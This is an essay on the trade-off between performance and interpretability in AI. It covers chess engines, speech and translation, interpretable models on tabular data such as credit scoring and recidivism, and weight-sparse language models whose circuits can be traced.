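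AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games and 64 more training the network. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 64 out of 100. This corresponds to a lead of about 100 points in Elo, the chess rating system in which a player *D* points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

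The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match didn't compare them at equal compute. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) mentions the debate over whether Stockfish would have done better with more compute. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of about 50 Elo. According to its 2021 release notes, Stockfish 14 was at least 400 Elo stronger than the 2016 version, a gain of about 80 a year. Elo differences measured under different conditions aren't exactly comparable, but AlphaZero's lead seems to have been worth roughly a year of Stockfish's normal progress.

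### A network inside Stockfish

The Stockfish developers ran a much fairer test in August 2020, when they added a small neural network that could replace the hand-written evaluation, while keeping the alpha-beta search. The idea came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. The network is fast enough for an ordinary processor because each move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation and reuse the rest.

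Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the version with the network was 92.8 Elo stronger than the version with the hand-written evaluation over 60,000 very fast games. Over 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight times as many processor threads, it was 89.5 Elo stronger. The network version won because its evaluations were better, even though a program using the network typically examines about half as many positions a second, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation.

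Both versions had the same search, machines and time, so the difference of about 90 Elo comes almost entirely from using a readable version of one component. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling the computation adds 50 to 70 Elo. At 60 Elo per doubling, the readable version would have needed about 2.8 times as much computation to catch up.

The gap then widened. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the first official release with a network was about 130 Elo stronger than the previous release. The developers kept the hand-written evaluation but stopped improving it. By 2023 the program used it only in nearly decided positions, though it still made up about a quarter of the code. The developers deleted it that August, and the accompanying note, *Remove classical evaluation*, reports a loss of about 2 Elo in each of three tests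 of 100,000 games. The project's documentation puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network. By the same rule of thumb, that gap corresponds to a factor of 18 in computing, but returns diminish at this level, so the true factor may be larger.

Some users were unhappy, and one complained in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a computer-chess forum discussion, that the network was a black box that offered nothing but strength. Stockfish still has its search, which people wrote and understand, but it no longer has a readable account of why it prefers one position to another.

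### Search and structure still matter

Chess programs that use a neural network get much of their strength from search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, with and without search. Leela's rating in the experiment's own tournament was 2292 when it played the move its network ranked highest, and 2858 when it could run 400 simulations per move. Another network, with 270 million parameters, played without any search and reached 2299 in the tournament and 2895 in fast games on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But this network had learned from moves that Stockfish had scored by searching, so it still depended on search done in advance.

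The strongest chess program of 2026, Stockfish, still combines hand-built and learned parts. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. It also reports that no language model had yet reached competition level by reasoning about chess in words.

Human ideas about chess have also returned as inputs to the networks. Stockfish 18's network receives inputs that directly show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 adds inputs for pairs of pawns. These releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo respectively, partly from other changes such as better training.

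Leela gained even more from a network designed around the board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input. Before the network calculates how much the squares influence one another, it adds a correction based on the overall position, so that a rook's square can easily draw on the squares a rook could reach. An earlier design treated the board as a line of squares, which put opposite corners far apart even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. The new design made Leela more than 100 Elo stronger and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. It also made the network easier to study, because researchers can trace its activity to particular squares.

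That result fits poorly with a strict reading of Sutton, since performance and interpretability both improved when people built in something they knew. But they built in the geometry of the game, and the network still learned for itself how to play well. Sutton allows for this in his account of computer vision, where he accepts that modern networks include a few simple assumptions about images.

### Speech and translation

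In the 1970s an American defence research agency, now called DARPA, paid several groups to build programs that could understand spoken sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In the final tests of 1976, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy understood 95% of the sentences and a system from the company BBN understood 44%, though BBN's system had to choose among about six times as many possible words at each point. Sutton describes this competition as a victory for statistics over knowledge of words and the vocal tract. But Harpy also contained plenty of knowledge about words and pronunciation, which its makers had combined into one large network of possible sounds for the program to search.

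The statistical approach became dominant over the following decade. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as parts of a vowel, each of which makes certain sounds likely. The program learns the probabilities from recordings, then searches for the chain that best explains a new recording. In 2011 a good system of this kind got 27.4% of the words wrong on a test set of telephone conversations. A team at Microsoft reduced this to 18.5% by using a deep neural network to score how well each sound fitted each state, while keeping the rest of the hidden Markov model. In 2016 another Microsoft team got 5.9% wrong on a different set of calls, about the same as professional transcribers.

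Early translation programs relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote. IBM's statistical system, Candide, learned instead from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. In an American government test in 1993, Candide scored 0.58 for fluency, against 0.54 for Systran, the leading rule-based system. Systran was better at conveying the meaning, which arguably mattered more, scoring 0.74 against Candide's 0.67. By 2007 there was far more translated text to learn from, and Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system.

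Neural networks overtook statistical translation systems more quickly. Researchers compare translations with a score called BLEU, which measures overlap with human versions on a scale from 0 to 100. On a standard English–French test in 2014, a neural network from Google scored 34.8, and a statistical system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3. In 2017 a new kind of network, the transformer, scored 41.8 on the same test. In 2016, human raters found about 60% fewer errors in translations from Google's neural system than in those from its phrase-based one.

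Each step made the systems harder to understand. A linguist could read Systran's rules, and could still look up which phrase pairs a statistical system had used and the probabilities it assigned them. The neural systems offered nothing similar. But the winners also had more data and computing power than the systems they replaced, so these scores, unlike the Stockfish test, can't be used to measure how much performance is lost by keeping a system transparent.

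### Where understood algorithms held on

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. For example, "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (not *b* or *c*)" is true if *b* and *c* are both true. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, and the formulas can contain millions of variables.

The standard method dates from the 1990s. The solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and picks again. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the choices that caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. For example, if *a* and *b* can't both be true, it adds "not *a* or not *b*" and doesn't try that pair again. This is a sort of learning, but every added condition follows logically from the original formula, and a second program can check that it does.

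Neural networks haven't done well as direct replacements for satisfiability (SAT) solvers. NeuroSAT, a network from 2018, solved 85% of the satisfiable problems in a test where each problem had 40 variables, which an ordinary solver finishes almost instantly. Learned systems have had more success at improving the solvers' code. In 2025 a team at Nvidia had AI agents based on language models rewrite existing solvers, and the resulting programs, which were still ordinary source code, beat the human-written winners of that year's international competition.

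Classical planners have a similar history, but language models have come closer to them. A planner receives a list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. It may judge which steps are promising by solving an easier version of the problem, in which nothing it achieves can later be undone. In a 2024 test on stacking blocks, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the problems. The planner Fast Downward solved all of them, in about a quarter of a second each. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions with misleading words, o1-preview's score fell to 52.8%. The change did not affect the planner because, like the programs Drew McDermott criticised, it does not use the meanings of the names.

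By 2025, GPT-5 could solve about as many tasks from standard planning domains as LAMA, a strong planner from 2011, though it did worse when the names in the tasks were scrambled. Language models have improved a great deal since, so they may now solve at least as many moderately sized problems as planners do. Planners still take far less compute to run.

In both fields somebody can state the problem exactly, and a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. A solver doesn't need knowledge about everyday objects. Chess also has exact rules, but there is no quick way to check whether a position is worth a third of a pawn to White. Stockfish now uses a neural network for that judgement, while ordinary code still does the exact part, working through moves and replies.

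### Replies to Sutton

In notes on Sutton's essay, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen argued that Deep Blue combined massive search with expert knowledge, including the rook rule and thousands like it. He also objected to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective. It could mean five years or a hundred, so it gives little guidance to someone choosing a method now. Nielsen guessed that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. A rough calculation supports him. Judged by peak speed, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about two centuries to do what the chips that generated AlphaZero's training games could do in four hours.

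Nielsen's other complaint was that Sutton's examples leave out most of what computers do. Programmers write operating systems and pocket calculator software by hand, and mathematical insight has done more than faster hardware to help with factoring large numbers. The complaint has held up only in part. Language models now write a large share of new software, but they still write mostly conventional code, because a calculator program needs less computing power and is more reliable than a network that has learned arithmetic.

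In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that learned systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed image networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, an ability the networks would otherwise have needed far more computing to learn. People also choose the shape of the network, label the examples and plan the training. Brooks wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including electricity and human work.

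The chess results of 2026 support Brooks on design, since Leela improved so much when people fitted its network to the board. They give less support to the case for legibility, because people can design a network or choose its data ingeniously without understanding what the trained weights do. Brooks's forecast was less accurate. He thought that ever larger training runs were not a sustainable way to make progress, but the frontier models of 2026 came from training runs much larger than any he was describing.

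Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that AlphaZero had not started from nothing, because DeepMind had built in tree search, a classic symbolic method. He was correct, and the Leela ratings show how much search can matter. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned its own model of how moves change a game but still used tree search. However, the case that strong systems need such built-in methods has become weaker. In 2024 Google DeepMind needed a formal proof language to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but in 2025 one of its language models reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English. Frontier models still use calculators, search engines and programs when they have access to them, so hybrids remain useful even where they aren't necessary.

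Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear victory for his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computing but said they are also a way to put in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He called them a dead end and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Since then, language models have kept improving quickly, partly because developers now train them heavily by trial and error on tasks such as programming and mathematics. This training is closer to what Sutton recommends, but it builds on the imitation of human text, which he considered the wrong starting point.

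### How much effort each side had

The objection that the losing, hand-built side had less money and fewer people doesn't explain the first chess result well. When the network arrived in August 2020, volunteers had been improving Stockfish's hand-written evaluation for twelve years, with a testing system that could detect gains of one or two Elo. The network came from another game and had received far less work, yet it won by about 90 Elo. It also benefited from the earlier effort, because its training data came from Stockfish's own searches.

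The later figure of 250 Elo is a less fair comparison, because by then all the effort was going into the networks. In the forum discussion, one user estimated that Stockfish 16 with its network switched off was still 30 to 40 Elo stronger in fast games than the last version before networks. The same user put it among the 14 or 15 strongest programs of any kind. Its hand-written evaluation had hardly changed, so most of that gain must have come from better search. Nobody knows what three more years of work on the evaluation would have added. The developers might also have tried a much more detailed evaluation that took as long per position as the network does.

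There is even less evidence for speech and translation. Most researchers stopped working on rule-based systems once statistical ones began to outperform them, and nobody gave linguists the budget that Google spent on neural translation to test how well their rules could perform.

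## Experiments on tabular data: where transparency costs little

Tabular data are laid out like a spreadsheet. Each row is one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a named quantity, such as income or the number of missed payments. Researchers can compare readable and opaque models more fairly on tabular data than in speech or translation, because they can train both kinds on the same rows and test them on the same cases. In several such experiments, the readable models performed about as well as the opaque ones.

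### Two readable ways to decide on a loan

Suppose that a bank wants to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. An invented one might look like this:

| Applicant's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Uses more than half of available credit | +1 |
| Applied for credit three or more times in six months | +1 |
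| Oldest account is more than ten years old | −1 |

In this example a total of 0 means a 12% risk of default, 1 means 27% and 2 means 50%, and the bank lends if the risk is below 30%. One applicant has missed no payments, uses 60% of her credit, has applied four times in six months and opened her oldest account 12 years ago. She scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and gets the loan. If her oldest account were only eight years old, she would score 2 and the bank would refuse. A sparse decision tree is about as small, but it consists of a short series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next one.

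The scoring system treats someone who uses 51% of their credit like someone who uses 95%. An additive model can tell them apart, because it has a separate curve for each input:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *p* is the risk of default, *b* is a fixed starting value, and each *f* is a curve that anyone can plot and inspect. For the same applicant, *b* might be −1.7, and the curves might add 0.6 for credit use, 0.5 for recent applications and −0.4 for the old account. The total is −1.0, which again gives a risk of 27%. If she used 95% of her credit, the credit-use curve might add 1.3 instead of 0.6, raising the risk to 43%, and the bank would refuse.

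A plain additive model can't represent interactions between inputs, for example that heavy credit use is dangerous only for people who have also missed payments. A tree can, and so can an additive model with a term that depends on both inputs.

Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand, but a computer can now search for the best one. Rudin describes programs that look for the model with the lowest value of

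(share of training cases it gets wrong) + *λ* × (size of the model).

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of cases to be worth including. Older programs took shortcuts, such as choosing one rule at a time, and might use 200 conditions when five would be enough. Newer ones can rule out huge groups of models without trying them, and often finish within minutes.

### Hoadley and the Fat Scorecard

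Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that accurate models generally have to be complicated, a conflict between accuracy and simplicity that he called the Occam dilemma. In a comment published with the paper, Bruce Hoadley, who worked at Fair, Isaac, the American credit-scoring company now called FICO, described results that did not fit this view.

Hoadley had 36 facts about each borrower. He divided the values of each fact into intervals and gave every interval its own weight, which makes an additive model whose curves look like staircases. The company's scorecards usually used about 15 facts. Hoadley found that every model with 27 to 36 facts did equally well on the test sample, so he chose the one with 27, which had 162 weights, and called it the Fat Scorecard. He then tried to account for combinations of inputs by adjusting the score for various groups of customers, but no adjustment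 improved the model.

The Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague of Hoadley's had earlier trained on the same data. It also beat a traditional, thinner scorecard on test samples from one, two and three years later, so its extra weights had not merely fitted quirks of the original data. Hoadley said he couldn't claim that this would work on every data set. The network was also tiny by later standards.

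Hoadley thought such contests depended partly on who went last. He expected that if his team showed Breiman its data and best result, Breiman would beat that result with a black box. But if Breiman then revealed his result, the team could beat it with a more elaborate scorecard. Hoadley jokingly called this the Ping-Pong theorem.

Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. He wrote that accuracy comes first in credit rating and stock prediction, and that interpretability can be "finessed". His example was a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks. To keep clients happy, the manager fitted simple trees to the networks' outputs and presented the trees as a post-hoc explanation.

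### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released a set of credit records with 23 inputs for a public competition. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues later compared several types of model on these data:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
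| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

A random forest averages many decision trees. Boosted trees are a long series in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Logistic regression is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The readable models did at least as well as the opaque ones. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one test portion to another, so most of the differences between models are too small to matter.

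Even smaller models came close. A single tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, and so did an additive model with 11 inputs, which took about three seconds to compute. The two work very differently, since the tree relies entirely on combinations of inputs and the additive model uses none. The two-layer model came from Rudin's own group and won a prize in the competition, although the organisers hadn't asked for readable models.

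But a readable model shows only how it reaches its own decisions, not why people default, and an equally accurate model may use different information. When the researchers scrambled the figures for how much of their credit borrowers were using, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, while the two-layer model's loss hardly changed.

### Three rules against 130 questions

American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to help decide on bail and parole. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

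- he is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The two methods make similar numbers of each kind of error, and both are right only about two times in three.

COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, so the comparison provides limited evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin notes that it would probably be an interpretable model if its owner published it. But she also reports that, for many types of crime, standard machine-learning methods predict new arrests about as accurately as interpretable ones do.

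Short rules also leave less room for data-entry errors because they need fewer answers. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. Judges may also not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. They would see this at once if the rules were short and published.

### Rudin's case

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, meaning that it isn't inevitable. She doesn't claim that every simple model can match every complex one. She argues that on tables with meaningful columns, a well-made simple model often performs about as well as a complex one, so people facing high-stakes decisions should try to build a simple one first. She said in 2019 that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

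Cynthia Rudin thinks the usual comparisons between interpretable and opaque models are unfair. A well-known DARPA diagram shows accuracy falling steadily as models become easier to explain, but it isn't based on data. It would also be unfair to compare a tree-building program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and attribute the difference in accuracy to interpretability.

Rudin also objects that benchmarks hold the data fixed, while in practice people correct their data as they learn more. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from repair notes and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. With the data held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved accuracy far more by showing readable models to the power company's engineers, who could spot mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions.

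Rudin also rejects the compromise of keeping a black box and explaining it afterwards. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, and if it matches only 90% of the time, users can't tell which explanations to believe. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all, because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

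Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and expert time to build, but she argues that this effort is small compared with the harm of a bad decision about someone's health or freedom. She suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

### Networks pretrained on tables

Rudin's examples come mainly from her own field, so larger benchmarks matter. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older survey by the statistician David Hand, which found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap could still be large enough to justify using a complex model.

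*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 real datasets chosen from more than 1,000. One type was the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees and can include joint curves for pairs of inputs. After tuning, its Elo rating was 1292, against 1532 for LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees, and 1569 for the best neural network. These ratings imply that LightGBM would do better on about 80% of datasets. But Elo counts only which model wins, not by how much, so a model that is always slightly worse gets a very low rating. The result is evidence that transparency usually came with some loss of performance, but not that the loss was large.

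Since then a new kind of neural network has moved well ahead. Its makers train it in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables, which a program generates from random networks of cause and effect. When it receives a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without any further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list the TabArena ratings at the end of October 2026. The best two networks of this kind, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, had about 1950, and LightGBM had 1411. At those ratings, the networks would be expected to beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. (The 2025 and 2026 ratings are on different scales.)

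In the same list, the best method for each dataset had on average 17% less error than LightGBM, but only 3% less than LimiX-2. For a yes-or-no prediction, 17% less error would mean, for example, an AUC of 0.83 instead of 0.80, an improvement a lender might well pay for.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) wrote that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems because they couldn't. That claim now looks too strong. Readable additive models were already somewhat less accurate than boosted trees in 2025, and pretrained networks have since overtaken boosted trees, so the gap between readable models and the best opaque ones has probably reopened on many tables. The gap may still be tiny on data such as FICO's, where very different methods level off at about the same accuracy.

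People know little about how these networks work inside. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports this for TabPFN, an early family of them. But developers can use such networks to make readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that outputs the curves of an additive model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained networks to choose which pairs of inputs should have a joint curve.

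### Which tables, and which readers

An average over many datasets can hide large differences between them. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and a 2025 version of TabPFN on 1,815 datasets, and each did best on about a third of them. It also found that rankings based on fewer than 50 datasets could change a great deal depending on which datasets were chosen.

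Readable models vary in the same way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, the Explainable Boosting Machine and a method that searches for a short formula were consistently among the best. For yes-or-no predictions, there was no stable ranking, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict from a dataset's properties which method would win, so a developer may have to try several. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models fall behind when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

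Most of these researchers also assume that a small model is an understandable one. Billa and colleagues measured understandability by proxies such as tree size and did not test it on people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's two inputs and their weights were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its big mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

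### Why the result doesn't carry over to language, vision or planning

A short model can work well on tabular data partly because people have already chosen what to measure and prepared the inputs, so the columns have meanings before training begins. At Fair, Isaac, early modellers turned 24 basic facts about borrowers into hundreds of candidate inputs and kept about 100. They also adjusted the weights by hand where they knew the data were weak. One input in the FICO data is itself a risk estimate from another source. The boosted trees relied on it heavily, but the most accurate additive model hardly used it.

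In language and vision, the system has to do that work itself. An additive model with one curve per word gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. This hardly matters for catching spam, but it makes the model useless for answering questions. A curve for a single pixel would be even less useful. Rudin also points out that these tasks have little of the noise that allows simple models to compete with complex ones.

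Another problem in planning is that small errors add up, as they do in Cyc's long chains of reasoning. A lender may not mind if a readable model makes one more mistake per hundred applicants. But if a planner gets each step wrong 2% of the time instead of 1%, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake drops from 61% to 36%.

Rudin's group has tried to extend its approach to images by changing the last part of a neural network. In an ordinary image classifier, the final layers combine many unlabelled signals into a classification. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues added a layer of prototypes, which are small pieces of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. The network compares each part of a new photograph with the prototypes, multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up into a score for each species. It can show a user which parts of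 the bird it matched to which prototypes. Those comparisons determine the classification, rather than being a post-hoc explanation of it.

Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. In the first experiments, on 200 species of birds, the change lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it for some networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Rudin's group, said that interpretable models could solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks.

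However, only the last stage of such a network is readable, because an opaque network still turns the pixels into the signals that the prototype layer compares. A user can see that the network matched this bird's throat to that sparrow's throat, but not whether it did so because of colour, texture or lighting.

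## Experiments on language models: how large the transparency tax is

Researchers have also built transparency into language models, and the penalties they report vary widely. One design needs hundreds of times as much computing as an ordinary model, while another has almost no penalty, according to its developers. The designs differ greatly in how much of the model they make readable.

### Removing most of the connections

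A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, a kind of network that keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Its layers read from the list and write back to it. Some layers contain neurons, which do calculations on one token's list, and others contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron is connected to almost every entry in the list, so tracing a signal soon means following thousands of paths.

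Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of these connections don't exist. After each training step, their program keeps the weights in every matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a tiny matrix has four weights, of which the program keeps two. If a step (exaggerated here) changes them from 0.9, −0.3, 0 and 0 to 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the program keeps 0.9 and 0.2 and zeroes the others, so a new connection replaces an old one. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the limit tightens gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.

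The models were trained on Python code and could process only 256 tokens at a time. To find out how they worked, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to the two in different ways.

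The next step is pruning, a search for the smallest part of the model that can do a task. The program gives every neuron, attention channel and point of access to the list an on-off switch. Switching a part off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current text. The program then adjusts the switches to reduce the model's error on the task, with a penalty for each part left on. The target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The parts left on and the connections between them are the circuit for that task.

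### How one model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works in two steps.

The first step happens at the opening quotation mark. One neuron becomes positive for both single and double marks, so it signals that a quotation starts there. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it signals which kind it is.

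In the second step, when the string is about to end, an attention head searches the earlier tokens for the signal that marks the start of a quotation. It then copies the signal for the type of quotation mark from that position to the current token. The model closes the string with a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

A reader who knows these two steps can predict what the model will do with any string in the task. Gao and colleagues also tested the explanation by freezing parts of the model. The model still did the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, but it did much worse when they froze only the circuit.

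The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues were therefore optimistic that someone could have found it by following connections, without having the task in mind. They were less hopeful about harder cases, such as the circuit described earlier that counts how deeply a list is nested. Its components have 283 connections, and the parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217.

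The overall method of the circuit for remembering a variable's type is clear, but some of its individual signals are not easy to name. When the code first gives the variable a value, an attention head copies the variable's name to the place where that value appears. When the name comes up again, another head uses it to find that place and fetch the type.

### What the sparse models gained and lost

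Gao and colleagues also pruned ordinary models with about the same training loss as the sparse ones. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller still, but made its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. However, they had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

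These results have several limitations. The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. In the more complicated circuits, a concept was often spread over several parts that also had other functions. Some parts carried information in how strongly they were active, so describing only when they switched on left some of that information out.

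The test of the circuits is also weaker than it could be. Freezing a part at its average value shows only that the task doesn't need the part's normal variation. A stricter test would replace the value with one from another, randomly chosen text and check that the answer stays the same. In early experiments, this test was much harder for the circuits to pass. In the title of a 2026 follow-up post, the researcher Jacob Drori warns that such circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning they may be easy to read without showing how the model really works.

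### Can people understand single weights?

Circuits explain a model one task at a time, and the same weight may do something else in another task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore looked at single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places.

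For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from", two words that Python programs use to load other code. The researchers removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied, which recovered all of the lost performance. Restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered none. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and apply to no more than half of the text. It also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text that the language model had not seen.

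By this standard, 15% of the non-zero weights in the OpenAI model had a reliable rule, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design as the story model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The rate was higher among the weights that mattered most, at roughly a quarter in the sparse models.

To explain one neuron that responds to numbers, the researchers looked at its nine incoming weights. Several of these handled numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. "Detects numbers" was a fair label for the neuron, but the weights also showed how it detected them.

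Most of the non-zero weights still had no reliable rule, perhaps partly because the rules could refer only to nearby words and not to meaning. Such rules couldn't describe a weight that responds to any mention of a person. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The study is good evidence that sparse training makes a network more readable than ordinary training does, but it also suggests that even a very sparse network is mostly unexplained at the level of single weights.

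### Why sparsity costs so much

Chip design is one of the main reasons for the sparse models' 100- to 1,000-fold tax. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, full blocks of numbers. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, these circuits still do all the multiplications, even though almost all of them are by zero.

A programmer can write code that skips the zeros, but it has to run on the chip's general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these are about 16 times slower than the specialised ones, doing about 60 trillion operations a second instead of about 989 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero. Skipping zeros also doesn't help with every part of training. A connection that is now zero may become useful later, so the program has to work out how much changing each possible connection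 would change the loss, including the connections that are now zero.

Better engineering could make sparse models more efficient. Many of their neurons, for instance, stopped doing anything during training, and the researchers hope to find ways to revive them. But the researchers don't expect sparse networks to catch up with dense ones, even on chips designed for the purpose. A chip has to deliver each non-zero weight separately to the right place, which takes extra wiring and leaves less room for arithmetic circuits. They conclude that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way.

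They instead suggested training a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If the same tax applied at that size, a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, about as much as the largest training runs of 2023 to 2025. A big laboratory could afford that, but the resulting model would be several generations out of date.

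A developer could also use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with simple translators between them at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar attempt on another task had a weaker effect. If this can be made to work on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, a developer could keep the ordinary model's efficiency and accept the transparency tax only for the explanation. The ordinary model would still be opaque, and the sparse model would be a readable but partial copy, so the explanation would be only as good as the match between the two.

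### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Other researchers require less than a traceable computation. In a concept bottleneck, a network must first estimate named concepts that people understand, then base its answer on them. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first estimate the size of bone spurs and the width of the joint gap. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the grade changes.

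The method needs a list of concepts and examples of each. A few concepts are enough for knees, but a general language model needs concepts for almost everything people write about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs made such a list and used it to train Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters.

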